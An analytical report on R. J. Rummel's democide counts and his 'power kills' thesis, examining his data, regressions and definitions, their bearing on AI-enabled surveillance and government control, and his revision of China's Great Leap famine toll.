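# Rummel's Democide and the Risk of Mass Killing under AI-Enabled Government Control

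## What Rummel meant by democide and by power

Democide is the murder of unarmed people by a government. The American political scientist R. J. Rummel (1932–2014) coined the word because "genocide" left out many of the people governments killed in the twentieth century, such as prisoners of war, political opponents and villagers shot in reprisal. In *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of his book *Death by Government* (1994), Rummel put the total for 1900 to 1987 at about 169 million, more than four times the number who died in battle. His main conclusion from the count was that the fewer checks there are on a government's power, the more people it kills.

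Whether Rummel was right matters to people who study artificial intelligence because governments already use AI to watch and sort the people they rule, and may come to use it in place of police and soldiers. If unchecked power leads governments to kill, these tools look like a risk factor for mass killing, meaning a condition that makes it more likely or larger in scale but isn't enough to cause it. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what Rummel counted as democide and what he meant by power.

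### The count

Rummel turned to the study of mass killing late in his career. According to Gleditsch (2017), in *Rudy Rummel*, he began with mathematical studies of conflict, funded largely by the US Department of Defense, and in the 1970s turned to a five-volume theory of conflict and war. His 1983 article helped make the "democratic peace", the claim that democracies do not fight one another, a mainstream research topic. He started out as a socialist, became a libertarian, and supported the Iraq War in 2003.

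Rummel had long assumed that war was the greatest killer. He recalled in *Truth is tough* that early tallies of killing by governments changed his mind. In 1988 he began a larger count with a grant from the United States Institute of Peace, mainly to test a theory he already held, that democracies are inherently nonviolent. Testing a theory is a respectable reason to collect data, but his belief in it may have influenced the figures that depended on his judgement.

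Many of Rummel's figures depend on his judgement. He did no archival work on most cases. He gathered over 8,100 published estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups, and worked out the lowest and highest plausible toll for each. He then chose a single figure between the two, the mid-estimate, which he meant to be prudent. His total of 169 million is the sum of the mid-estimates; the high estimates add up to nearly 360 million. Gleditsch notes that the mid-estimate for the Soviet Union is 62 million, within a range of 28 million to 127 million. Rummel called his figures rough approximations and expected later research to depart from them. He published his sources and calculations in *Statistics of Democide* (1997) so that others could check them, and he later raised the world total to include deaths under colonial rule and in China's great famine.

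### The definition, clause by clause

Rummel modelled the concept of democide on the ordinary crime of murder. *Definition of Democide*, the second chapter of the 1994 book, gives its core meaning as the "intentional government killing of an unarmed person or people". Two kinds of act fit this definition.

The first kind is action designed to kill. A government may kill people for their religion, race, class, politics or speech, or because they are related to someone it wants dead. It may also kill people regardless of who they are. Soviet and Vietnamese communist authorities ordered subordinate units to kill a set number of "enemies" and let the units choose them, and Rummel wanted a word that covered murder by quota. This kind also includes massacre, lethal forced labour, imposing living conditions that kill, and directly targeting noncombatants in war.

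The second kind does not require officials to want anyone to die. When officials caused deaths through a knowing and reckless disregard for life, Rummel treated the deaths as intended, and he called this practical intentionality. It covers deadly prisons and camps, fatal torture, medical experiments that kill, deportations in which people die on the way, and famines or epidemics in which the authorities withhold aid or knowingly make matters worse. He compared it to a household that keeps a girl captive, works her all day, barely feeds her and watches her waste away. His historical example is the Soviet system for transporting prisoners to labour camps, in which hundreds of thousands died of cold, heat, hunger or violence. Rummel counted these deaths even though the regime wanted the prisoners' labour and lost it when they died.

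So for a large class of deaths, whether they count as democide depends on what officials knew and when. Rummel wrote that a famine may be democide if high officials purposely let the conditions continue and issue no public warning, and he gave the Ethiopian famines of the 1970s as his example. Deaths from a crop failure that high officials never learn about would not meet that condition. Better monitoring could therefore raise the democide total without any additional deaths, because a government that can watch a famine develop district by district can much less plausibly claim ignorance.

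Rummel also defines "government" broadly, to include a party that governs in practice, a rebel army that holds territory, and private killers whom officials encourage or tolerate, such as the death squads of Guatemala and El Salvador.

Three exclusions set the outer edge:

- Executions for crimes that most of the world treats as capital, such as murder or treason, unless the government invented the charge.
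- The killing of armed civilians during a riot or mob action.
- Civilian deaths in an attack whose primary target is military.

War makes the last of these hard to apply. Workers killed when bombers hit a munitions plant are war dead, and so are children killed when a navigation error causes a bomb to hit their school. But if the attackers knew of a high risk to the school and recklessly went ahead, the children are victims of democide. Rummel based this distinction on the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols, which he applied whether or not the warring parties had signed them. He therefore counted as democide the British and American firebombing of German and Japanese cities, the atomic bombings, and the food blockade of Germany during and after the First World War. The Protocol he quoted on indiscriminate attack dates from 1977, so he applied it retroactively to the bombings of the Second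 World War.

Democide includes people whom a government kills for their politics. The United Nations genocide convention of 1948 leaves them out because it protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. Rummel and the political scientist Barbara Harff independently arrived at the term politicide for such killings. The convention also covers some acts that are not democide because they kill nobody, such as preventing births within a group or transferring its children to another group, if the intent is to destroy the group.

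| Act | Democide | Genocide | Politicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi gassing of Jews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soviet execution of purged party members | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japanese army working prisoners of war to death | Yes | No | No |
| Forcible transfer of a group's children, in order to destroy the group | No | Yes | No |
| Bomb aimed at a munitions plant strikes a school by accident | No | No | No |

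Democide therefore counts only deaths. A state could imprison a tenth of its population, and if every prisoner survived, its democide would be zero. Rummel's measure would thus miss much of what a surveillance state does to people.

### Why power should kill

Rummel summarized his findings as "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely," which this report calls the power thesis. He capitalized "Power" to mean government power together with the people who hold it and the agencies and instruments they use, such as ministries, armies and camps.

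Rummel's explanation begins with a free country, where churches, unions, companies, parties, government departments and newspapers compete. Most people there, including officials, belong to several groups, so their loyalties pull them in different directions. He called these pulls cross-pressures. A political elite needs a shared and nearly fanatical purpose to murder part of its own population, and cross-pressures make such a purpose hard to form. If a few leaders formed one anyway, a disaffected colleague could leak the plan and a reporter could print it. People who are used to losing a vote and trying again next year are also less inclined to use violence.

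In Rummel's account, a shift in power can lead to mass killing when all of those institutions belong to one hierarchy. He thought that every society rests on a settlement among its groups that reflects their relative strength, and that the settlement breaks when those strengths shift, for example because a leader dies or a war begins. If the shift favours rulers who fear some group, bear it a grudge or think its members less than human, they need only an occasion to start killing, such as an assassination, an attempted coup or a famine. He observed that most democides took place during or just after a war or revolution. Rulers may kill to keep power, by removing possible plotters and frightening everyone else, or to serve an ideology that has no place for groups such as landlords or Jews. Where nothing stops the killing, it may become an ordinary instrument of policy.

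In Rummel's account, power is a necessary cause of democide but not the only one. Hatred, ideology and scarcity speed up the killing once power is absolute or close to it. By contrast, the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats fanatical belief as the main danger, and superintelligent AI as something fanatics might use to entrench their rule. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. He thought most of it served to remake human behaviour, and that threats had to be carried out on a huge scale before anyone believed them. If Caplan is right, a ruler who feels perfectly secure may still kill when he wants strongly enough to change how people behave.

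Democracies are awkward cases for Rummel because, by his own count, they killed large numbers of foreigners, mostly by bombing cities. He answers, most fully in *Democide in Totalitarian States*, that unchecked power can develop inside a democracy, above all in wartime, when the military gains authority and censors restrain the press. Britain's raids on German cities fit this answer, since the government told the House of Commons that they were attacks on military targets. Hiroshima fits less well because, although the planning was secret, President Truman announced the bombing within a day. The argument also risks being circular. If every democratic massacre proves that power was unchecked somewhere, no massacre could count against the thesis. Testing it requires measuring the checks on power separately from the killing.

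### Constraint and control capacity

Rummel's concept of power combines things that AI may separate. He defined a totalitarian state by three features: no constitution or rival body, such as a church or union, limits the government; the government does not answer to the public through regular, competitive elections by secret ballot; and it uses its unlimited power to control every part of society, from business and schooling to the family. He placed authoritarian governments in the middle of his scale because they crush political opponents but leave most of social and economic life alone.

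The first two features concern constraint, meaning anything that can stop or punish rulers who order killing, including officials who refuse. The third concerns what a government does to society, which requires control capacity, the ability to observe, identify, locate and coerce people. A government can have this capacity without using it. Rummel's statistical work combined constraint and control in one index, which scores a regime on both its distance from democracy and the depth of its control. This was a reasonable shortcut for the twentieth century, because a government that wanted to control everything first had to remove whatever stood in its way.

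AI can increase a government's capacity for control without changing the constraints on its power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveilling large populations, and cites the international market in the technology as evidence that it has spread beyond authoritarian states. A police force in a working democracy can buy face recognition and still answer to judges, reporters and voters, so under Rummel's mechanism the purchase alone should not produce democide.

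AI can also weaken constraint directly. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) identifies two limits that this need places on them. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits, and the recruits can refuse orders. Automated forces would loosen both limits, even if the government knew no more about its citizens than before. Greater control capacity and weaker constraint can also reinforce each other. Unrest is a check on rulers, so a state that uses its control capacity to predict and shut down protests also removes a constraint.

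Rummel's most lethal case suggests that the absence of checks on power matters more than surveillance technology. The Khmer Rouge ran a poor farming country without computers and, by his estimate, killed over 31 percent of the population in under four years. They used coercion extensively but had very little surveillance technology, and no institution in Cambodia could stop them. One case proves little, but it does show that mass killing does not require advanced monitoring. For future cases, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly holds that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

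### How the death tolls entered the AI debate

The best-known use of these numbers in writing about AI comes from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. Its newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* opens with the claim that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, and adds that future ones could be far worse. The longer profile behind it, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, examines whether such a regime could last for millennia. Past regimes fell to foreign enemies, resistance at home, or the trouble that follows a dictator's death. AI might remove all three threats by giving one state a decisive military lead, exposing resistance early, and pursuing a dead ruler's goals indefinitely.

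80,000 Hours gives no source for its figure of 100 million deaths. Caplan's chapter gives the same figure for civilian deaths. On a web page about communist crimes, Caplan relied on Rummel's ranking of the most murderous regimes, so some of these numbers probably go back to Rummel. However, they do not all count the same deaths. Rummel's 1994 total for totalitarian regimes was near 138 million and left out the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, which the 80,000 Hours profile includes in its list of atrocities. The profile first says that the listed events killed tens of millions and "perhaps over 100 million", but later drops the "perhaps".

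The order of magnitude still holds, but the figure supports less than its place at the top of the argument suggests. It shows how bad totalitarian rule has been, but not how AI would change the killing. The profile's own probability estimate is for a regime that never ends. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that someone attempts it and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds, which gives about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century. This is different from the chance of mass killing, because a regime could entrench itself and kill few people, or kill millions and collapse within four years, as the Khmer Rouge did.

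Interest has since widened from totalitarian states to concentrated power in general. 80,000 Hours now lists "extreme power concentration" among its core problems, and Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, warns that advanced AI could make power much more concentrated than it has ever been. This is close to Rummel's own subject, which makes it more surprising that no published study appears to combine democide data with any measure of AI surveillance.

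Applying Rummel's finding to AI-enabled control is therefore an inference rather than an established result. It requires knowing whether the killing in the regimes he studied resulted from a lack of constraints on government or from the government's capacity for control, and a single combined index cannot separate the two. It also assumes that a pattern found among governments that relied on informers, card files and conscripts will hold for governments that can rule without them.

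## The 214 regimes on which the power thesis was tested

Rummel (1997), in *Statistics of Democide*, tested whether power kills by comparing each government's death toll with a score for how much power it had. He found a strong link between a regime's power and the total number of people it killed. Power explained the share of its population a regime killed per year much less well, and that measure is closer to what someone assessing a future government would want to know.

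### From 432 regimes to 214

Rummel counted governments by regime, which *The Social Field Of Democide*, one of the book's statistical chapters, defines as a government with particular political characteristics that last for a definite period. One country could therefore have several regimes. Russia had three: the tsars until 1917, Kerensky's government for part of that year, and the Bolsheviks afterwards. Using the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr's dataset on political institutions, Rummel counted 432 state regimes between 1900 and 1987 and found estimates of democide for 141 of them.

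The boundary between one regime and the next is partly a matter of judgment. Gurr divided Soviet history at 1922 and 1953, when Stalin died, while Rummel treated everything after the Bolshevik coup as a single regime. For India since 1950, Rummel separated out the emergency of 1975 to 1977, when the government censored the press and arrested opposition leaders, but Gurr did not.

Gathering political, cultural and economic data on all 432 regimes would have been too much work, so in *Democracy, Power, And Democide* Rummel kept the 141 regimes that had killed and added 73 that, as far as he could tell, had not. He picked these 73 by hand, looking for countries where power had shifted sharply from one regime to the next and trying to represent every culture, level of development and type of government. Two of the 73 were Austrian, the autocracy of 1934 to 1938 and the democracy that followed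 the Second World War.

This selection raises the base rate, the share of regimes that kill at all, from 33 percent (141 of all 432 regimes) to 66 percent (141 of the 214 in the sample), because Rummel kept every regime that killed but only a quarter of the 291 that apparently did not. Suppose the sample includes 20 killers and 10 non-killers with some type of government. Two in three such governments appear to kill. If each of the 10 non-killers represents four real ones, the true figure is 20 out of 60, or one in three.

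Rummel's sample resembles those used to study rare diseases, where researchers compare all the patients they can find with a small number of healthy people. Such comparisons can be sound, but they work best when the healthy people are chosen at random, and Rummel did not choose his 73 regimes without democide that way. The sample alone doesn't show whether he included too many or too few powerful governments that killed no one. His data can show that killers tended to have more power than non-killers, but not how likely a government with a given power score is to kill.

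Some of the 73 may also have killed people without anyone recording it. Rummel noticed that only four regimes in his data had killed between 1 and 999 people, the same number as had killed over ten million. He thought secrecy and lack of foreign interest had hidden perhaps a dozen or more small cases. These cases would hardly change the world total, but they would make the division between the two groups less clear.

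Rummel also uses the number 214 for a different set of regimes in the book. For some descriptive statistics, he added 214 hypothetical regimes with no democide to the 218 killers in his full list and treated the total as his 432 state regimes. But 77 of those 218 killers were rebel armies and other non-state groups, so by his own count he needed 141 killers and 291 regimes with no democide. The error does not affect the regressions, which use the 214 regimes he actually selected.

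For each regime, Rummel added up everyone it had killed during its existence, up to 1987, using his mid-estimates. He then added 1 to the toll and took the logarithm to base 10, so a toll of zero stays at 0, a toll of about a thousand becomes 3, and a toll of a million becomes 6. This was reasonable because on the original scale the Soviet Union lay nearly 45 standard deviations above the average and would have determined almost any result. But Rummel himself warned that the way researchers transform their data can decide whether a correlation comes out "high or low, positive or negative".

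### What TotalPower measures

Rummel collected seventeen measures of a regime's politics, some from other scholars and some of his own making. They included whether it had an elected legislature, whether it was communist, and how much power traditional elites such as clan leaders and aristocrats held. He then used component analysis, a method that finds groups of measures which tend to rise and fall together. The largest group ran from democratic regimes at one end to totalitarian ones at the other. To represent it he built an index from two scales, each running from 0 to 9:

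**TotalPower = totalitarian scale + (9 − democracy scale)**

A full democracy with no totalitarian features scores 0 + (9 − 9) = 0. A fully totalitarian state with no democracy scores 9 + (9 − 0) = 18. A dictatorship that allows no elections but leaves churches, firms and families mostly alone might score 2 on the totalitarian scale and 0 on the democracy scale, for a total of 11. One point less democracy therefore raises the total as much as one point more control over society.

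Rummel distinguished TotalPower from a second measure, political power, which rests mainly on Gurr's coding. Political power covers how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits that person faces, whether one person rules, and how centralized the state is. Saudi Arabia can score higher than the Soviet Union on this measure because its absolute monarch had no legislature or Politburo to deal with. The Soviet legislature was largely impotent, but by the 1970s the Politburo could restrain the leader to some extent. The Soviet Union scores higher on TotalPower because the state ran the economy, the press and the schools, while Saudi Arabia, by Rummel's description, still had some independent institutions.

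The distinction matters because TotalPower predicted killing and political power mostly didn't. When Rummel tested the two together, TotalPower was the better predictor. When he removed TotalPower, the totalitarian scale did best, and when he removed that as well, the democracy scale still did better than political power. An unaccountable ruler was apparently less dangerous than a state that reached into all of society. On the face of it, penetration of society accounts for the link between Rummel's index and killing. If so, AI-enabled control is worrying because it could make that penetration much easier.

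The result can be read in other ways. In Rummel's theory, penetration leads to killing because a state that absorbs the churches, unions and newspapers has destroyed the institutions that could have stopped it. On that reading, the totalitarian scale measures lost constraint better than Gurr's index, which covers only formal politics. A state that monitors its churches by computer but leaves them independent would then be less dangerous than one that closes them. The scale may also reflect ideology, since many of the regimes at its upper end were communist and had set out to remake society.

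Rummel's data can't show which of these readings is right because control and lack of democracy almost always occurred together. None of his regimes scored high on both the democracy scale and the totalitarian scale. He plotted the killing against the two scales in three dimensions and filled that empty corner by extrapolation. A democracy with very deep surveillance, which AI may make possible, would sit in or near that corner.

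### What went with killing

The simplest result is a correlation of .50 between TotalPower and the logged toll of domestic democide. Squaring the correlation shows that the two measures share 25 percent of their variation. In 1995 Rummel had reported .55, or about 30 percent, for the same pair. Both correlations are respectable for data of this kind but leave most of the variation unexplained.

Rummel next ran regressions, which estimate how well several measures together account for a toll. He included the squares and cubes of the political measures. The best predictor of domestic democide was the square of TotalPower. When the index is squared, a rise from 2 to 4 adds 12 points, while a rise from 16 to 18 adds 68. The toll is also expressed as a logarithm, so equal steps on it multiply the number of dead. The estimated toll therefore grows faster and faster as a regime nears absolute power.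 Rummel took this as "clear verification" of his thesis.

Rummel found the same pattern when he sorted regimes by type. Democracies killed the fewest of their own people, authoritarian regimes killed more, and totalitarian regimes killed by far the most. Even the sum of his high estimates for one type fell below the sum of his low estimates for the next. When he split the index into five bands, only one regime in the top band had killed fewer than 1,000 of its own people. But the lowest band did not differ significantly from the second, nor did the middle band from the fourth. The results are good evidence that the extremes differ, but they give little help in judging what happens when a somewhat repressive government becomes slightly more so.

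*Statistics of Democide* reports controls for ethnic and religious diversity, culture, wealth, education and size, none of which removed the link between power and democide across the whole sample. However, the link was weaker among Christian regimes and disappeared among African and Muslim ones. The book's chapter on social diversity shows that in countries with above-average diversity, power was less central to domestic democide and was also associated with the killing of foreigners. Rummel warned against assuming that power and killing go together in the same way everywhere, though his slogan about absolute power leaves this out. The exception for African and Muslim regimes matters to anyone applying the thesis to a government in Africa or the Middle East.

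### How well the regression fitted individual regimes

In the final regression of *The Social Field and Democide*, Rummel reduced twenty-four candidate variables to six: the square of TotalPower, several measures built from war deaths, rebellion deaths and national power (which he indexed by population), the number of refugees, and a measure of how far society rested on family or clan. The six variables had a multiple correlation of .84 with total democide, domestic and foreign combined. They accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, which Rummel called remarkable for social science.

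The .84 reflects all six variables together, so it does not measure the strength of the link between power and killing alone. A few of the other variables would be of little use to a forecaster. No one knows how many people will die in a regime's wars until it has fought them. The number of refugees is even less useful, because people flee from mass killing and the number may therefore be a result of democide. Still, the square of TotalPower was the strongest of the six variables, with a t-value of 7.9. A t-value compares an estimated effect with its uncertainty, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant.

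Rummel then compared the toll the regression gave for each regime with his own estimate.

| Regime | Rummel's estimate | Regression's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 62 million | Over 100 million |
| Nazi Germany | Almost 21 million | Near 5 million |
| Mexico | Over 1 million | Under 100,000 |
| Italy after fascism | About 1,000 | Over 10,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, these errors are smaller than they look. The regression put three of the four regimes that killed over ten million people in the right category, and the fourth one category too low. Of the ten that killed between one and ten million, it placed four correctly and five one category too low. It missed badly on the tenth, Mexico, which Rummel attributed to a system of deadly forced labour and an unusually barbarous civil war, neither of which his political measures captured. The regression also underestimated the killing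 by two Portuguese regimes, which took place in the colonies, and by Idi Amin's Uganda, where many people died at the dictator's whim.

Rummel was more forgiving when the regression predicted too many deaths. He noted that its Soviet figure fell within his own range, whose upper end was far above his mid-estimate. For Somalia and Afghanistan, he suggested that the true tolls might be as high as the regression implied. He may have been right, but if he explained low predictions by special circumstances and high ones by undercounting, few results could have counted against the model.

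A forecaster would worry most about false alarms. The sample included 77 regimes that had killed fewer than 1,000 people or none at all. The regression classified 43 of them correctly and gave false alarms for the other 34 (44 percent), nearly all of which it placed in the next category up, with thousands of victims. Since Rummel sampled only a quarter of the non-killers, a complete list would produce many more false alarms, assuming the regimes he left out resembled the ones he included.

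Rummel fitted the equation to the 214 regimes and then checked it against the same 214, so none of this was prediction in the ordinary sense. He acknowledged this in *War, Rebellion, and Democide*, where he wrote "predict (postdict actually)". It would have been fairer to fit the equation to regimes before 1945, say, and test it on later ones.

### The annual rate

Total deaths are an odd basis for judging how dangerous a type of government is, because they also depend on how many people a regime rules and for how long. If two regimes each kill one person in 10,000 every year, their inhabitants run the same annual risk. But at that rate, a regime that rules a million people for five years kills 500, while one that rules 100 million for fifty years kills 500,000.

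Rummel's annual rate deals with this by dividing domestic democide by a regime's population and its years in power, which changes the ranking of regimes a great deal. Each year, the Khmer Rouge killed one in 12 Cambodians, communist Vietnam killed one in 833 people, and communist China one in 952. Although China's total was over seventeen times Cambodia's, Rummel wrote that a person with the choice would presumably prefer to live in China.

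For the annual rate, the multiple correlation fell from .84 to .41, so the variables accounted for about 17 percent of the variation. Only national power, not TotalPower, was significantly related to the rate. That relationship may be an arithmetic artefact, since Rummel measured national power by population and the rate has population in its denominator. His account is also not quite consistent. Earlier in the same chapter, he wrote that the effect of squared TotalPower did extend to the annual rate, though less strongly, and that squared TotalPower was the best predictor when he used political measures alone. Its influence seems to have weakened once he included other variables.

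This weak result was a setback for the thesis, because Rummel had argued in 1995 that democratic restraints should limit the share of the population killed each year as well as the number. He offered several explanations for it.

Rummel first considered the effect of dividing by population and duration, which removes their influence and so reduces the correlation with anything related to them. He conceded that this could not explain the missing link with power. His own assumptions make the missing link more puzzling. He held that power has little influence on a regime's population or lifespan, and if so, dividing by them should remove irrelevant variation and make the effect of power easier to see.

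His main explanation was that power is necessary for intense killing but not sufficient. Many regimes, powerful and weak, had rates close to zero, and all the high rates were among the powerful ones. A regression estimates a general rise, so it fits poorly when power raises the maximum rate but most regimes stay near zero. This is a fair point, but it changes what a risk assessor can conclude from the thesis. A high power score would mean that very intense killing had become possible, but it would be little guide to whether the killing was likely.

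Rummel also fitted more flexible curves to the rate, using powers of TotalPower up to the seventh. The curves rose steeply near the top of the index, which he took as a sign that absolute power multiplies the intensity of killing. This evidence is weak because only 29 of the 214 regimes scored 14 or more, and a seventh-power curve can bend sharply to fit a single extreme case such as Cambodia.

Rummel may have overlooked a simpler cause of the 17 percent. He added 1 to every democide variable before taking its logarithm, which makes no difference to a toll in the millions but could greatly distort a rate. If he expressed the rate as a percentage, as he did in his 1994 book, the Khmer Rouge rate of 8.3 percent becomes 0.97 after the transformation, China's 0.105 percent becomes 0.04, and a regime that killed nobody gets 0. The Chinese communists, with 35 million deaths, would then look almost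 the same as a government with none. One or two extreme regimes would dominate the result, and the 17 percent would reflect the transformation more than power.

Rummel published the data for all 214 regimes, so somebody could rerun the analysis with a better-scaled rate. The claim that more power means more killing is well supported for lifetime totals in his data. Whether it also holds for yearly risk is open until someone does that analysis, and it would be wrong to cite the .84 as evidence that it does.

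### Coding, selection and timing

Few published datasets on democracy covered every regime from 1900 to 1987, so Rummel assembled his own scales and had to judge many cases himself, after years of reading about the killings. A coder who knows what happened in Cambodia may find it hard to give the Khmer Rouge anything but the highest totalitarian score, and if knowledge of the killing influences the scores, they will predict it for that reason.

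Saudi Arabia fits the power thesis if it is classed as authoritarian, because it killed relatively few people, but it is an exception if it is classed as totalitarian. Rummel used both labels. Saudi Arabia is his standard example of an authoritarian regime in the 1997 book, but he listed it as totalitarian in his *Democratic Peace Q&A* (2005). In a 2017 assessment of Rummel's work, Harff objected to the thesis on the grounds that Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds.

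Harff also wrote that, as far as she knew, Rummel had never reported an empirical test of his thesis, and that he could have used Gurr's data for one. She was mistaken about the tests, since the 1997 book contains many. Her suggestion about the data is still a good one, because Rummel used Gurr's coding mainly for political power, the measure that performed worse. The measure that performed better rested on scales he had put together himself.

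Harff's broader view is that power permits mass violence but is not its root cause, which is close to Rummel's own statement that power is necessary but not sufficient. But Rummel thought that near the top of the scale, power itself begins to push regimes towards killing. Harff instead emphasised rulers' particular aims, and observed that the largest tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, came from attempts to rebuild society according to an ideology. Rummel's regression included no direct measure of how strongly rulers held such aims.

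Rummel's way of choosing variables also inflates the results. He added and removed them one at a time until he had the best fit, judged partly by significance and partly by what he called "intuitive and theoretical substantive fit". With twenty-four candidates and an author who expects a particular answer, some variables will look significant by chance. This can't explain away a t-value of 7.9, but that value is calculated as if the 214 regimes were independent of one another. The Soviet Union installed several of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and they set up labour camps on the Soviet model. Counting each as a separate confirmation overstates the evidence.

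Rummel was reassured that many statistical methods gave him the same answer. But they all used the same tolls and political scores, so an error in either would have affected every result. After the book appeared, Rummel raised his figure for colonial democide from 870,000 to some 50 million. Most of the colonial powers were not totalitarian, so the new figure would add deaths mainly at the lower and middle levels of TotalPower.

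Lifetime totals also hide when the killing took place. The Soviet Union has one TotalPower score and one toll for seventy years, so 1937 and 1975 count as the same regime with the same power. The deaths in its civil war of 1918 to 1922 help to account statistically for killings in the 1930s that had nothing to do with that war. Rummel acknowledged that his correlations describe a regime's general disposition and do not mean that war and democide happened together.

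In *Democide Through the Years*, Rummel tried to recover the timing of the deaths by assigning them to individual years. Where he had no dates, he spread a regime's toll evenly over its lifetime. Democide and the number of people under totalitarian rule rose together until the Second World War. Afterwards, the population under totalitarian governments stayed near its peak for some thirty years while the killing declined. Over the whole period, the correlation between the two was only .25.

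Rummel asked whether this refuted him. He answered that totalitarian regimes do most of their killing when they seize power, as they destroy the old elite and force through a new social order. Within a decade or so, the original revolutionaries have died or been purged, their successors are less fanatical, and some of the unworkable plans have been dropped. That is a plausible history of Eastern Europe, but it means that power stayed high while something else, perhaps zeal or fear of rivals, rose and fell and determined how many people were killed in a given year.

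Rummel also reported a correlation of .988 between yearly democide by totalitarian regimes and yearly democide by all regimes. Totalitarian regimes committed most of the killing in the total, so a high correlation is nearly true by definition and gives the power thesis little support. His more useful regression left out totalitarian democide and used the populations under democratic and totalitarian rule, together with deaths in war and rebellion. Its multiple correlation was .77.

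The risk from a new system of control depends as much on when a government gets it as on the level of control it provides. Rummel's yearly data suggest that a government is most dangerous soon after it takes power and while it is trying to transform the country. An established police state that installs better cameras may therefore be a smaller risk than a revolutionary movement that inherits them when it takes power. A single score for a regime's whole lifetime would not capture this difference.

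### Killing abroad

TotalPower had no significant relationship with foreign democide. Regimes tended to murder more foreigners when they lost more people in their wars and had greater national power. Rummel argued that power also kills indirectly, by causing wars and rebellions, but its correlation was only .16 with war deaths and .27 with rebellion deaths, which means it explained about 3 and 7 percent of the variation in them.

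Power did seem to affect when regimes killed. Democratic and authoritarian governments that committed democide usually did it during or just after a war or rebellion. The more power a regime had, the more often it killed at other times, as Stalin did in the 1930s. War gives a government secrecy, emergency laws and an excuse. A totalitarian government may already have the secrecy and the laws, and may have less need for an excuse.

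Rummel had expected to find no link between power and foreign democide. He attributed this to the unchecked power that can develop in parts of a democracy at war, which he called islands of power. His index covers only the central government, so a democracy keeps its low score even when one part of the state acts like a dictatorship towards foreigners.

The idea is plausible, but Rummel did not test it. He said he had not measured the islands, so the data show only that his national index fails for foreign victims. To find out whether islands are the reason, someone would have to score particular commands and agencies on secrecy and oversight, without looking at how many people they killed, and then compare the scores with the death tolls.

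If he was right, a country's overall score is a poor guide to what its armed forces will do abroad. Courts and voters may restrain a government's treatment of its own citizens but have no say over an air force's targets. An assessment of AI-enabled control would then have to look at the agency that operates the system and at who can stop it, whatever the country's record on democracy.

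## China's famine of 1959 to 1961 and deaths by neglect

Until 2005, Rummel did not count the people who starved during China's Great Leap Forward as victims of democide, although he put their number at about 27 million. He then changed his mind about what Mao Zedong had known and added 38 million deaths to China's democide, his largest revision for any single country.

In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialize a very poor farming country within a few years. The Communist Party gathered peasants into huge communes with shared kitchens, closed the private grain markets, and moved tens of millions of people from farms to steelworks, dams and cities. The famine that followed was worst in 1960. Whether its victims belong in a count of government murder depends on whether Mao showed what Rummel called practical intent, a knowing and reckless disregard for life.

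### From zero to 38 million

Rummel (2005), in *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*, explained why he had left the famine out. He had believed that local officials exaggerated their harvests out of fear, so leaders in Beijing thought they had grain to export. In his earlier view, the leaders stopped the exports and bought food abroad once investigators reported mass starvation. He had therefore concluded that Mao's policies caused the famine, but that it was not democide because Mao had been misled.

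Jung Chang's *Wild Swans* and the biography of Mao she wrote with Jon Halliday changed Rummel's mind. He now held that Mao had known about the famine from the beginning and had not cared. He also replaced his own famine toll with Chang and Halliday's figure of 38 million. His total for the Chinese communists rose from 38.7 million to 76.7 million, which put them above the Soviet Union. This change and his higher figure for colonial rule raised his world total for the century from 174 million to 262 million.

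Rummel trusted the biography's account of Mao because of its hundreds of interviews and long bibliography, and did not examine the evidence himself. At least one claim he took from it does not fit the chronology. He wrote that Mao tried to take still more food from the peasants until a meeting of 7,000 party members overruled him. But the meeting took place in January 1962, about a year after the government had begun importing grain and taking less from the peasants.

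He may also have counted some people twice. His old total already included 10.7 million killings between 1959 and 1963, none of them from the famine. Estimates of famine deaths usually count all deaths above the normal rate, including those in labour camps or from beatings. For example, the historian Frank Dikötter's toll of 45 million includes at least 2.5 million people whom officials beat or tortured to death. In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda considers that figure a weakly supported guess.

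Rummel's definition did not require such a strong claim about Mao. It would have been enough that Mao learned people were starving and recklessly carried on. The evidence for this is better, but it would justify counting only the deaths that came after he knew, whereas Rummel, who had at first counted none of the famine deaths, later counted all of them.

### How the famine worked

The disaster began with false harvest reports. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, and by September officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield thirty times as high. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, list 22 provinces that overstated their grain harvest that year, from Jilin at 13 percent to Shandong at 308 percent. The vice-premier for agriculture knew the reports were inflated and marked them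 down, but he still guaranteed Mao at least 375 million tonnes, when the real harvest was about 200 million.

Because China's leaders believed they had a grain surplus, they cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959 and exported 4.2 million tonnes, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The economist Mao Yushi, who lived through the famine in a Shandong village, calculated in *Lessons from China's Great Famine* (2014) that these exports could have fed 20 million people for a year.

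Officials had good reason to lie, because in 1958 Mao had removed provincial leaders who doubted his plans and promoted men who praised them. At a party conference at Lushan in the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Leap and the false reporting in a letter to Mao. Mao denounced him as the head of an anti-party clique. In a London Review of Books review of two histories of the famine, the political scientist James C. Scott describes how one leader after another who had shared Peng's doubts then turned against him. The purge of doubters extended to the villages. Mao also suspected that peasants were hiding grain, and the party sent people to search for it.

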